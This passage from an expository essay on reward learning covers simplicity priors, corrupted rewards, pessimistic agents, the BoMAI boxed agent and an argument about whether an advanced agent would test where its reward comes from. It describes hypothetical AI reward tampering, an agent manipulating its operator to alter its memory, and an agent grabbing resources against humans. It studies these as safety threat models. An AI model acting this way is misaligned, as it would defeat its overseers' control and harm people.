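The reply then compares planners and rewards with laws and initial conditions. A physicist could propose a universe that starts empty and has a single law listing everything that will ever happen. By the same construction, this theory is almost as short as the shortest correct one. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics, so the argument about Vera may prove too much.

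The comparison shows that near-minimal degenerate rivals are not unusual, but physicists can use experiments to test what their theories imply about new situations. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the program is already given what Vera would do in every situation, and that information doesn't settle which of her choices are mistakes.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the true split is also the shortest way to generate the behaviour, and neither side has proved its answer. The reply's most doubtful assumption seems to be that a brain contains a separate planner and reward function. If it doesn't, the shortest program might simulate the whole brain, and somebody would still have to decide which of its processes count as wants. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions of this kind would take 30 bits to record and reduce the prior weight of the true split by a factor of about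 a billion.

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is needed besides data and simplicity "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's motives, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

Examining how a person makes decisions might also help show what they want. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could read her decision procedure and found that it used only the cards and called when she would probably win, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would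 first need to know which signals in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, so this evidence also depends on further assumptions.

### When the reward itself may be wrong

An agent that receives rewards directly can face a similar problem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. They write the observed reward in state $s$ as

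$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward and $C_s$ describes how that state corrupts it. In most states, $C_s$ might leave the reward unchanged. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1.

If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Regret here is the shortfall in true reward, not observed reward.

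The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption is adjusted to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two environments add up to 100. Suppose the best policy in each environment would earn 100 and the worst would earn 0. An agent that earns 70 in one earns 30 in the other, where its regret is 70. The most it can guarantee in both is 50, with a regret of 50.

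The robot might ignore the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes may be false and the reward for showers correct. The data fit either possibility, as with Vera's reversed preferences.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption breaks any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore also study much easier cases, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, many states have high rewards, and only a limited number of states are corrupt. They prove that a Bayesian agent can still do almost as badly as possible in these cases, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

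Such an agent explores and then settles in the state it thinks is best. In another environment that produces the same observations, that state is corrupt and nearly worthless, while a different state has a true reward of 1. If there are 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 in reward per step.

This result holds for almost any prior, so a simplicity prior would not normally avoid it. But it concerns the worst environment in a class. An agent whose prior happened to suit its actual environment could do very well there, and we can't infer from the theorem how often this would happen.

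### Feedback from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward for a state only while it is in that state. The robot receives information about the shower's reward only when it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can also learn about the rewards of other states.

Suppose the observed reward is 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, and at most one of these places corrupts what the robot learns there. With ordinary feedback, three possibilities remain: both rewards are correct, the shower is really worth 0, or the kitchen is really worth 1.

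Now suppose the robot can ask about both places from either one, and gets the same answers in both. Those answers could be wrong only if both places were corrupt. At most one is, so the robot can conclude that the shower is worth 1. If somebody in the kitchen had told it that the shower was worth 0, it would at least have known that one of the two answers was wrong.

The general theorem covers environments in which at most $q$ states outside a known safe set are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q = 2$, five observing states are enough, because at most two of the observations can be wrong and so the majority is correct. If the agent can also always get from any state to any other, its average regret per step falls to zero.

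Everitt and colleagues suggest several sources of such feedback. People could evaluate the robot's behavior after it returns to a laboratory where they have checked its sensors. The robot could also learn from stories, which can describe almost any situation and be told almost anywhere. Observing a human supervisor helps less, because the supervisor's actions mostly reveal the value of states that are easy to reach from the current one.

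The agent can't learn from its own rewards that the laboratory is safe or that at most $q$ states are corrupt, so someone has to supply these assumptions. They are plausible for broken sensors, since a sensor that fails in the shower may work in the kitchen. But a supervisor who is mistaken about showers may make the same mistake in every room, and a majority vote can't correct reports that are all wrong in the same way.

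### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment, because several world-models may fit its past decisions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much the observer can still infer.

They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can measure this utility, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original environment. Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments whose effects depend partly on blood pressure. The system then has to treat patients who also take another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

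Suppose 40 per cent of the original patients already had that blood pressure level. Among them, everyone given treatment A recovered, as did half of those given treatment B. Nobody knows how the other 60 per cent would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Treatment A could therefore work for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and B for 20 to 80 per cent.

Suppose two world-models both fit all the data. In the first, option A works for 80 per cent and option B for 20 per cent, so a system that has learned this model will choose A. In the second, A works for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent, so the system will choose B. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned.

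Sometimes the data do rule out a decision. Suppose 90 per cent of the original patients already had the relevant blood pressure, and patients who both had it and recovered made up 80 per cent of everyone given A and 30 per cent of everyone given B. Under the new drug, A must then work for at least 80 per cent of patients and B for at most 40 per cent. The system will choose A whichever compatible model it has. In general, the observer can rule out a decision exactly when some other decision is better on every compatible model.

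Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. One definition of fairness is that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, and past behaviour also never reveals whether the agent's world-model implies this.

These limits are compatible with Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, which shows that an observer can recover an agent's world-model from its choices under a very large set of interventions. Here, the observer may have seen only one environment. A simplicity prior could help the observer guess which model the agent has, but only if the agent's learning favours simple models in a similar way.

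Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the observer can measure what the agent wants. The observer can still make some predictions if the measured utility is closely related to the agent's real goal, but can make none without knowing anything about how the two are related.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

An agent that can't break a tie could keep both models and choose actions that are acceptable on either. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent that does this. It ranks its world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a chosen figure $\beta$, such as 95 per cent. It then judges each policy by the worst model in this set $\mathcal M^\beta$:

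$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal M^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h),$$

where $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ is the value of following policy $\pi$ from history $h$ if model $\nu$ is true.

In the earlier example, the familiar action always gives 0.5, while the untried action gives 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. Suppose the agent assigns the good environment a probability of 0.9. An agent that maximised expected reward would try the untried action. With $\beta$ at 95 per cent, the pessimistic agent has to include the bad environment in its set, so it keeps taking the familiar action.

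Without help, the agent might never learn that it was in the good environment. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, possibly a person, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent uses Thompson sampling to draw one world-model and one model of the mentor, then calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true. The agent defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

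Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would always take the new action. The agent draws the good environment with probability 0.9. In that environment the mentor's average reward is 1, while the agent is guaranteed 0.5. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the margin is below 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the agent asks for help with a probability of about 22 per cent at each step. Once the mentor has taken the new action and received 1, the agent knows that the environment is good and can take the action itself.

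Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. For example, if heads is worth 1 and tails is worth 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

### The guarantee about new events

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ within certain limits of computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

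$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of a pessimistic model divided by $w(\mu)$. This model matches the true environment until $E$ occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever.

Until $E$ happens, no data can distinguish the two models, so the gloomy model stays in the agent's set if $\beta$ is high enough. Any plan that immediately causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds a better plan or asks the mentor. The same underdetermination that was an obstacle to learning makes the agent safe here, and its designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

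By the same mechanism, an agent that took both the distal and the proximal model seriously would do the useful work for a reward of 0.55 rather than hold up the paper, which might bring only 0.4. Cohen and Hutter offer this use of pessimism only as an informal motivation.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of one half, perhaps because the agent has watched its mentor for a long time. If describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, a simplicity prior makes $c_E$ about one in a million. According to the formula, keeping the chance of causing $E$ below 1 per cent then means leaving out models with a total probability of no more than about five in a billion.

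An agent this cautious will also avoid harmless new events. It has models that predict a bad outcome from flooding the building and from painting a wall green, and its data are not evidence against either prediction. It can do something new only after the mentor has done it, and the mentor may not think of the best ideas. The mentor might also cause a disaster, which the guarantee does not cover.

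The approach has other drawbacks. Nobody can run the general version of the agent, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The true environment must also be among the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter note that Gaskett, experimenting with a different kind of agent in 2003, found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

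A less demanding form of caution is to avoid maximising reward. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that explores, lists the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, and picks one at random. If corrupt states are rare and good ones are common, it will probably pick a good one. Under their assumptions about easy environments, if at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the average regret to about 0.06 per step. But the method gives little protection if most states with very high observed rewards are corrupt.

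Neither form of caution reveals what Vera wants. A helper that kept both explanations of her behaviour and rated each dish by the lower of its two possible values would rate curry and salad at −1 and pasta at 0, so it would bring her pasta every night. It could do better by letting her order for herself, but only if she usually orders what she wants.

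## Which model counts as simpler

A simplicity prior can break a tie between models only if one is simpler than the other. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so two researchers could both favour the shorter model and still choose different ones. This problem is more serious when the models are close in length. A change of notation may be enough to reverse a difference of three bits, but almost no reasonable change of computer will reverse a difference of a hundred thousand.

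### Changing the computer

Let A and B be two universal computers. Because A is universal, somebody can write an interpreter that makes A behave exactly like B. If this interpreter is $c$ bits long, A can run any program written for B at an extra cost of $c$ bits, so for every object $x$,

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c.$$

The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter of $c'$ bits. Neither constant depends on $x$, so changing the computer changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, a result called the invariance theorem.

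The theorem is often taken to make Kolmogorov complexity objective, and for very long objects it nearly does. If both interpreters are 300 bits long, the two complexities of a million-bit file differ by at most 0.0003 bits for each bit of the file. But the models of the box and the camera might differ by only a few bits, and then 300 bits is a lot. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Distal model | Proximal model | Prior odds |
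|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A | 1,000 bits | 1,010 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the distal model |
| Computer B | 1,210 bits | 1,190 bits | about a million to 1 for the proximal model |

The order reverses even though neither model's length changes by more than 300 bits, the limit set by the theorem. Ruling out a reversal would require a gap on one computer of more than $c + c'$, which is 600 bits here. That is only about 75 characters of text, and an interpreter for a practical programming language is usually far longer.

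Sterkenburg explains that the theorem's value depends on whether we fix the computers or the sequence first. For any two fixed computers, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequence gets longer. But if we fix the sequence first, we can then choose computers that make the complexities differ by any amount. The tie between the box and the camera is an example of this second case. The agent's history keeps growing but the two models do not, so the gap between their complexities never becomes negligible.

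It is easy to design a computer that makes whichever model we like the simpler one. Suppose computer C outputs the proximal model whenever a program starts with 0, and when a program starts with 1, runs the remaining bits as A would. C is universal, and on C the proximal model takes 1 bit and the distal model takes 1,001. Nobody would choose C except to get this result. But to exclude C by requiring a simple computer, we would need a way to measure the simplicity of computers, which raises the same question again.

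### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in ordinary language in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before an arbitrary date, say 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

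The date in our definition of "grue" doesn't by itself make "grue" more complicated than "green", because which word needs a date depends on the words we start with. Suppose some people grow up with the word "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to blue things first examined before 2030 and to green things otherwise. To explain "green" to them, we would have to say that a thing is green if it is grue and first examined before 2030, or if it is bleen and not examined before then.

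Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it to make predictions and have not used "grue". That is a fair description of which words people trust, but it isn't a reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a numerical example that makes a similar point. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. We see that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and want to know what it does to 0. The obvious guess is $f_1(x) = x$, which gives 0. But

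$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with the result reduced to its remainder after division by 19, also fits all three observations, and it turns 0 into 9. In total, $19^{16}$ functions fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers.

We can't justify preferring $f_1$ to $f_2$ by the size of its family. $f_1$ is one of only 361 straight lines in this system, and a rule from such a small family would be unlikely to fit three observations by luck. The same is true of $f_2$, which is one of the 361 functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. That second family looks contrived to us, just as "grue" does, and counting functions can't explain why.

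Experience doesn't settle the matter either. Expecting straight lines to work in the next problem because they worked well in earlier ones is itself a prediction from past data. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies across problems. After any number of solved problems, each possible answer to the next one occurs in equally many of the possible continuations. A learner that starts with no preference between functions will therefore never acquire one by observation.

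### A universal prior that prevents exploration

A bad choice of computer does limited harm to a predictor, because it only adds a constant to the convergence bound, but it can harm an agent much more. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable policy there is a universal prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI will keep following that policy as long as the agent expects a reward that isn't too close to zero.

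Suppose the policy is always to take the familiar action, and let $\xi$ be the ordinary mixture of all computable models. We add a "hell" model, which makes the same predictions as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever does anything else, all its later rewards are zero. We build a computer on which the program for hell is the single bit 0 and every other program needs ten extra 1s at the front. Hell has a prior weight of 1/2, and all the other models together have at most 1/1,024, so the prior odds are at least 512 to 1 in favor of hell.

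While the agent follows the policy, hell and the rest of the mixture give every observation the same probability, so these odds never change. With the rewards and discounting of the earlier example, following the policy earns a reward of 0.5 at each step and is worth 5 in total. Breaking the policy is worth at most 10 if the agent is not in hell, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 513, so the expected value is less than 0.02 and the agent never does it. It would consider breaking the policy only if following it earned a reward of less than about 0.002 per step.

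The ten extra bits add only about 7 to the bound on the agent's total squared error. The agent still predicts the results of the familiar action very well, and it never tests its other predictions. A change of computer that barely affects a predictor's accuracy can therefore permanently determine what an agent does. An agent using Thompson sampling would eventually draw some other model and try something new, which would be good for it unless the hell model were true.

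Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on a similar gloomy model, but it can ask a mentor for help, which AIXI with a dogmatic prior cannot do. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory because its behaviour and measured intelligence both depend on the choice of universal computer. This considerably weakens the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible.

### Sterkenburg's criticism

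A defender of simplicity might recommend a sensible prior over a dogmatic one, which is deliberately perverse, but Sterkenburg objects that the theory gives no reason to call it sensible. All universal priors have the same guarantee of good prediction in the long run, and that guarantee is the main argument for any of them. Preferring one universal computer to another therefore requires a further argument, which will look very much like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

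He also doubts that the universal prior is a useful gold standard for practical programs to approximate. For any prediction program that a real computer can run, we can design a universal computer on which that program is the only one that runs within some limit on time or program length. The program then counts as an approximation to the universal prior defined by that computer, so the advice to approximate a universal prior excludes none of these programs.

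A defender can reply that the choice between universal priors matters less as data accumulate, because their predictions converge with probability 1 when the data come from a computable source. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. The convergence holds for the exact priors, which nobody can compute, but two computable approximations need not converge. So a defender who appeals to approximations to answer the complaint about incomputability can't also appeal to convergence to answer the complaint about arbitrariness.

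Sterkenburg concludes that every learning program we can run has some restrictive bias, and that designers would do better to study that bias than to try to approximate a universal method. For the box and the camera, this would mean asking which model a given design favours and whether we want it to.

### Simple for whom

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with much of this criticism. They accept that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity, since we can always invent a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior favours. For example, if a prior gives the proximal model a probability of 1/8, a suitable code describes that model in 3 bits. They also cite Leike and Hutter's result that universal priors can distribute their probability in any way over sequences of a given finite length.

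Ebtekar and colleagues give up on absolute simplicity and instead measure how accessible information is to a particular learner. To give somebody the text of *Hamlet*, we could send all of it or a compressed file. If they have an internet connection, a short command that downloads it is enough, and if they know the play by heart, we need only send the title. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything the learner already has its information vantage point. Formally, this is a string $q$ that the universal computer can look things up in, and the prior favours programs that are short given $q$.

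They prove a guarantee for this prior. Let $p$ be the code of a rival predictor and $x$ the data. Up to a constant that depends only on the computer,

$$L(q, x) - L(p, x) \;\le\; I_q(p : x),$$

where $L(q,x)$ is the total log loss of the prior that uses $q$, $L(p,x)$ is the rival's, and $I_q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that $p$ saves in describing the data for someone who already has $q$. If the rival's code contains the results of the next 100 fair coin tosses, it can do about 100 bits better. A rival that anyone could download contains nothing about the data that isn't already in $q$, so it can beat this prior only by the constant.

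Ebtekar and colleagues say that using the wrong universal computer is therefore not a problem for a learner. If the learner has access to a better one, $q$ contains an interpreter for it, and a short program can find that interpreter. This seems a good answer to the objection that the choice of computer is arbitrary, at least when the gaps are large, but it helps less when they are small. A learner that keeps a thousand models in a numbered list needs about 10 bits to point to most of them, but fewer for a model that someone has put at the front. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about the imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. Directions to *Hamlet* would normally be as long as the play, but they would be short if the librarians had put it on an altar.

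Like the convergence theorem, this guarantee gives no reason to prefer either of two models that fit the data equally well. But this defence does give us a better question about the distal and proximal models: how much does an agent with a given background have to add to describe each one?

### The chess program and the agent with a camera

Cohen told Hear This Idea that which model is simpler depends on the task. Suppose an agent has to learn to play chess from rewards alone. On the distal model, it gets a reward when it wins. On the proximal model, it is on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a game of chess, and it gets a reward when that computer records a win. Cohen thinks the distal model is so much simpler that an agent planning rationally would spend no time on the proximal one.

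An agent that works in the outside world already has to understand computers, cameras and the people who use them. Cohen argues that once its model includes all this, it takes very little extra complexity to define the reward as the number the camera records instead of the number on the box.

We can express both cases as description lengths by separating what the two models share from what each has to add. Cohen gives no figures, so all of these are invented:

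| | Chess agent | Agent with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | 5,000 bits (chess) | 200,000 bits (people, computers, cameras, the box) |
| Added by the distal model | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Added by the proximal model | 100,012 bits (a planet, a computer, the source of reward) | 13 bits |
| Gap | 100,002 bits | 3 bits |

The shared part cancels when we subtract one length from the other. The camera agent's models are much longer than the chess agent's, but they differ much less in length from each other. Its odds are only 8 to 1 for the distal model. The chess agent's odds are $2^{100{,}002}$ to 1, a number with about 30,000 digits. Overcoming them would take about 10,000 results as strong as the one from the sheet of paper, and the agent can get results only by making chess moves.

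If the interpreters are 300 bits long, the invariance theorem implies that changing the computer can alter the gap between two models by at most 600 bits. The distal model therefore remains simpler for the chess agent, but the order could easily reverse for the agent with the camera. Simplicity is a robust guide when one model includes a whole planet that the other omits, but when the models differ in one line, their ranking depends more on the programming language than on the models.

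Which model is simpler can depend as much on what the agent knows at the start as on its task. Suppose we give the chess agent a copy of the World Wide Web, one of Ebtekar and colleagues' examples of $q$. The agent can then look up much of what it needs to describe a planet and a computer, so the proximal model might need far fewer than 100,000 extra bits, even though the task is still chess. Similarly, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a world containing several similar agents is simpler than one containing very different agents, because much of one agent's description can be reused for the others.

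The proximal model also has several versions. The reward might equal the number in front of the camera, the output of the character-recognition program, the number sent down the wire or the number stored in memory. If each of these is 3 bits longer than the distal model, each has 1/8 of its weight, and together they have half of it. Their combined probability is 1/3, which is enough for AIXI to hold up the paper in the earlier example with one action left. If it considered only one of the four versions, it would do the work. (The distal model may have versions of its own, such as one on which the reward equals the goodness of the world itself, and these would push the other way.)

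Cohen assumes only that an advanced agent in a setting like this one won't find the distal model vastly more plausible, not that the two models are always close in length. He says this assumption could be true of one agent and false of another, or true of the same agent only under some ways of rewarding it.

### Making the proximal model longer on purpose

Designers may be able to widen the gap if it depends on how the agent gets its rewards. One of the interviewers suggested holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these numbers don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a way to tell it. Suppose they have a button that they press whenever the number is wrong, and the agent receives no reward while they press it. The distal model doesn't change, but the proximal model now has to be something like "the reward is the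 number the camera sees, unless somebody is pressing the button". The proximal model can predict any reward for the times when the button is down, because the agent receives no reward then that could contradict the prediction.

If the extra clause takes 15 bits, a gap of 3 bits grows to 18, and the odds for the distal model rise from 8:1 to about 262,000:1. Cohen suggested that designers might keep making changes like this until the agent had a "huge inductive bias" against the proximal model. He said he would like others to investigate this, and didn't claim that it would work.

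This may not work. One clause about the button covers every press, so pressing it a thousand times lengthens the proximal model no more than pressing it once. To lengthen it further, the designers would need many unrelated exceptions, and the agent might find a short description that covers them all. One such description may already exist. If the button stops the number before the computer stores it, then another version of the proximal model, on which the reward is whatever the computer stores, needs no clause about the button and stays as short as before.

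### Charging for memory

Cohen's earlier work also faced the problem of a model on which the reward is whatever the computer stores. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an idealised agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They gave it a prior that penalises memory instead of relying on program length.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back observations and rewards. It acts in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward in the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode. Influencing anything outside should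 therefore not increase the reward BoMAI is trying to maximise.

BoMAI has to learn all this, however, and two models fit its experience. In the first, the reward is the number the operator gives, and in the second, it is the number stored in the computer. The models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory. If the second model is right, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes that memory. BoMAI plans with its single most probable model, so even a slight preference for the wrong one would be enough to cause trouble.

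Cohen and colleagues use the fact that the second model has more to calculate during an episode. To predict the episode's rewards, it has to compute what the operator will do outside and how this will affect the memory. The first model only has to simulate the room during the episode, and can update the outside world afterwards, before the next episode begins.

They therefore let each world-model use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells, $\ell$, during an episode. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

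$$\beta^{\ell},$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The weight must also depend on the model's program, but Cohen and colleagues leave open exactly how, because their safety result doesn't need it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the wrong model, which includes the outside world, needs 50 more cells than the other but has a program 10 bits shorter. If program length counts in the usual way, the shorter program multiplies the wrong model's odds by 1,024. With $\beta = 0.9$, the memory penalty divides them by about 194, so the wrong model is still favored by about 5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty divides them by $2^{50}$, and the wrong model has practically no chance. A severe enough penalty can thus outweigh a preference that comes from the choice of programming language.

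In a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) note that other researchers had already designed priors that penalise running time, but that their own result requires a penalty on memory.

### The assumption about memory

Cohen and colleagues' safety theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. They call a model benign if its rewards for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. The assumption is that any model that is not benign, but predicts the results of the agent's policy accurately enough, uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. Given this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

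A model might need very few extra memory cells to predict that a certain message will lead the operator to change the computer's memory. Keeping track of a room and a city plausibly takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone, but the model could make this prediction with a crude rule instead of simulating the whole city. It could also be slightly inaccurate about the room and use the cells this saves for the outside world. The assumption excludes this for models that are accurate enough, but nobody has proved it.

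The theorem doesn't specify how small $\beta$ has to be, and a severe penalty can weaken the bound on how much BoMAI relies on its human mentor. BoMAI learns partly by letting the mentor choose its actions for whole episodes, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. If the true model needs a lot of memory, a small $\beta$ can greatly reduce its prior weight, which makes the bound much weaker. The theorem also covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn from its mentor's episodes that opening the door brings no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

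They looked for evidence for the assumption in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning with a public leaderboard. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that used one and scored above the median. They represented memory by the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by the number of variables in the task's state.

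Environments with more state variables generally had wider networks. The task of balancing a pole on a cart has 4 state variables, and its network had 24 units. A lunar lander has 8 variables, and its two versions had networks of 64 and 128 units. Two walking tasks with 24 variables had networks of 400 and 1,600 units. One exception was the network for a pendulum with 3 variables, which had 8 units, fewer than the 20 for a car on a hill with 2 variables.

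Cohen and colleagues say that this doesn't settle the matter and that they mainly wanted to show that the assumption is testable. The evidence is weak, since the programmers chose the widths and a smaller network might have done just as well. Several of the agents also learned which actions are good without learning a world-model. The two walking tasks have the same number of variables, so the fourfold difference in width must have some other cause, perhaps that one task is harder. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, as the world contains BoMAI's room, but they found no existing data for one.

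## Would an agent test where its reward comes from, and what would it find

An agent with a camera might give the proximal model a probability of only one in a thousand and still find a quick experiment worthwhile, if that model would allow much higher rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run the experiment and then give up the distal model. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation, 2022), and Cohen went through its assumptions one at a time with Hear This Idea.

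### Four assumptions

The argument begins by assuming that the agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out what brings reward, and the remaining rounds to collect as much as it can. Experience with earlier games will often suggest an answer, but sometimes the agent will have several plausible ideas and need to try them out. People who look at the box and the camera can think of both models, so an agent this capable would think of both too. (Cohen accepts that an agent might do well at a narrow task without any such reasoning.)

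The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes considering what it could learn from an action. Cohen doesn't think every advanced agent has to plan this way, and says he has designed one that doesn't. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do, unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent it.

The agent must also not start with an overwhelming preference for the distal model. A chess program may well have one, but an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers probably won't. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say they have in mind an agent without strong innate convictions about "minor" details of the world.

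The last of the four assumptions is that the agent can test the two models without giving up much reward. Cohen thinks this is very likely, because a brilliant agent that can act in the outside world has a huge number of options, and some of them will usually allow such a test.

The last three assumptions depend on one another. An agent that strongly prefers the distal model may still run a test if doing so gives up almost no reward, and an agent with a weak preference may skip a test that would give up a lot. So whether a preference is "overwhelming" depends on how much reward the agent would give up by testing and how much it could gain.

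### The test with the paper

Holding up the sheet of paper shows the camera a different number from the one on the box. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a variant in which the agent is rewarded when its camera detects a smiling person. The test there is to glue a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

Here are four things the agent might do, with the numbers from the earlier examples:

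| Action | Box | Camera sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Useful work | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Hold up the paper | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Useful work with the paper in place | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The reward matches the camera's reading in every row. To refute the proximal model, the agent would need a case in which the reward differed from the camera's reading. Nothing it does to the box can produce such a case, because the box affects the reward only through the camera. The test can therefore refute only the distal model.

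The agent could also refute the camera model by interfering further along the channel. If it sent a 1 down the wire while the camera saw 0.4, it would receive a reward of 1. Each such experiment favours a model on which the reward comes from somewhere nearer to the agent's own computation. This stops only when the agent reaches a link it can't interfere with, and its experiments can't distinguish between models that differ only beyond that link.

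A world-model, as AIXI uses the term, predicts the reward that the agent receives. Suppose that in one model, the true reward is the number on the box, but the agent receives whatever number the camera reads. This model treats the 0.9 as a false reading, much as someone who warms a thermometer with their hand doesn't conclude that the weather has changed. But it still predicts a received reward of 0.9 when the paper is in place, just as the proximal model does, so AIXI would make the same plans with either.

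To treat the 0.9 as a mistake, the agent would need a goal other than the reward it receives, and would have to use rewards only as evidence about that goal. In slides, de Font Reaulx (2026) suggests that biological reward signals work somewhat like this, as evidence about a hidden quantity. Cohen also describes reward as an observation that an algorithm treats as evidence about its goal, but this doesn't reassure him, because the agent can interfere with that observation. Like the household robot whose sensor failed in the shower, an agent that used rewards as evidence would still need some assumption about which ones to trust.

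Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar ambiguity. Suppose somebody records a person's actions and sends them to the machine that runs the program. On the distal model, the person acted to bring about good things and avoid terrible ones. On the proximal model, the person acted to get human-like actions entered into the machine, which also happened every time. Cohen thinks the program would again have a reason to test which model is right, though it might find the proximal model too implausible to be worth testing.

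Cohen and Hutter conclude that an agent that adopted the proximal model would try to use all the energy it could get to protect its camera from interference, leaving none for people. This conclusion also requires assuming that the agent has some way of gaining so much power and that it would beat any humans who tried to stop it.

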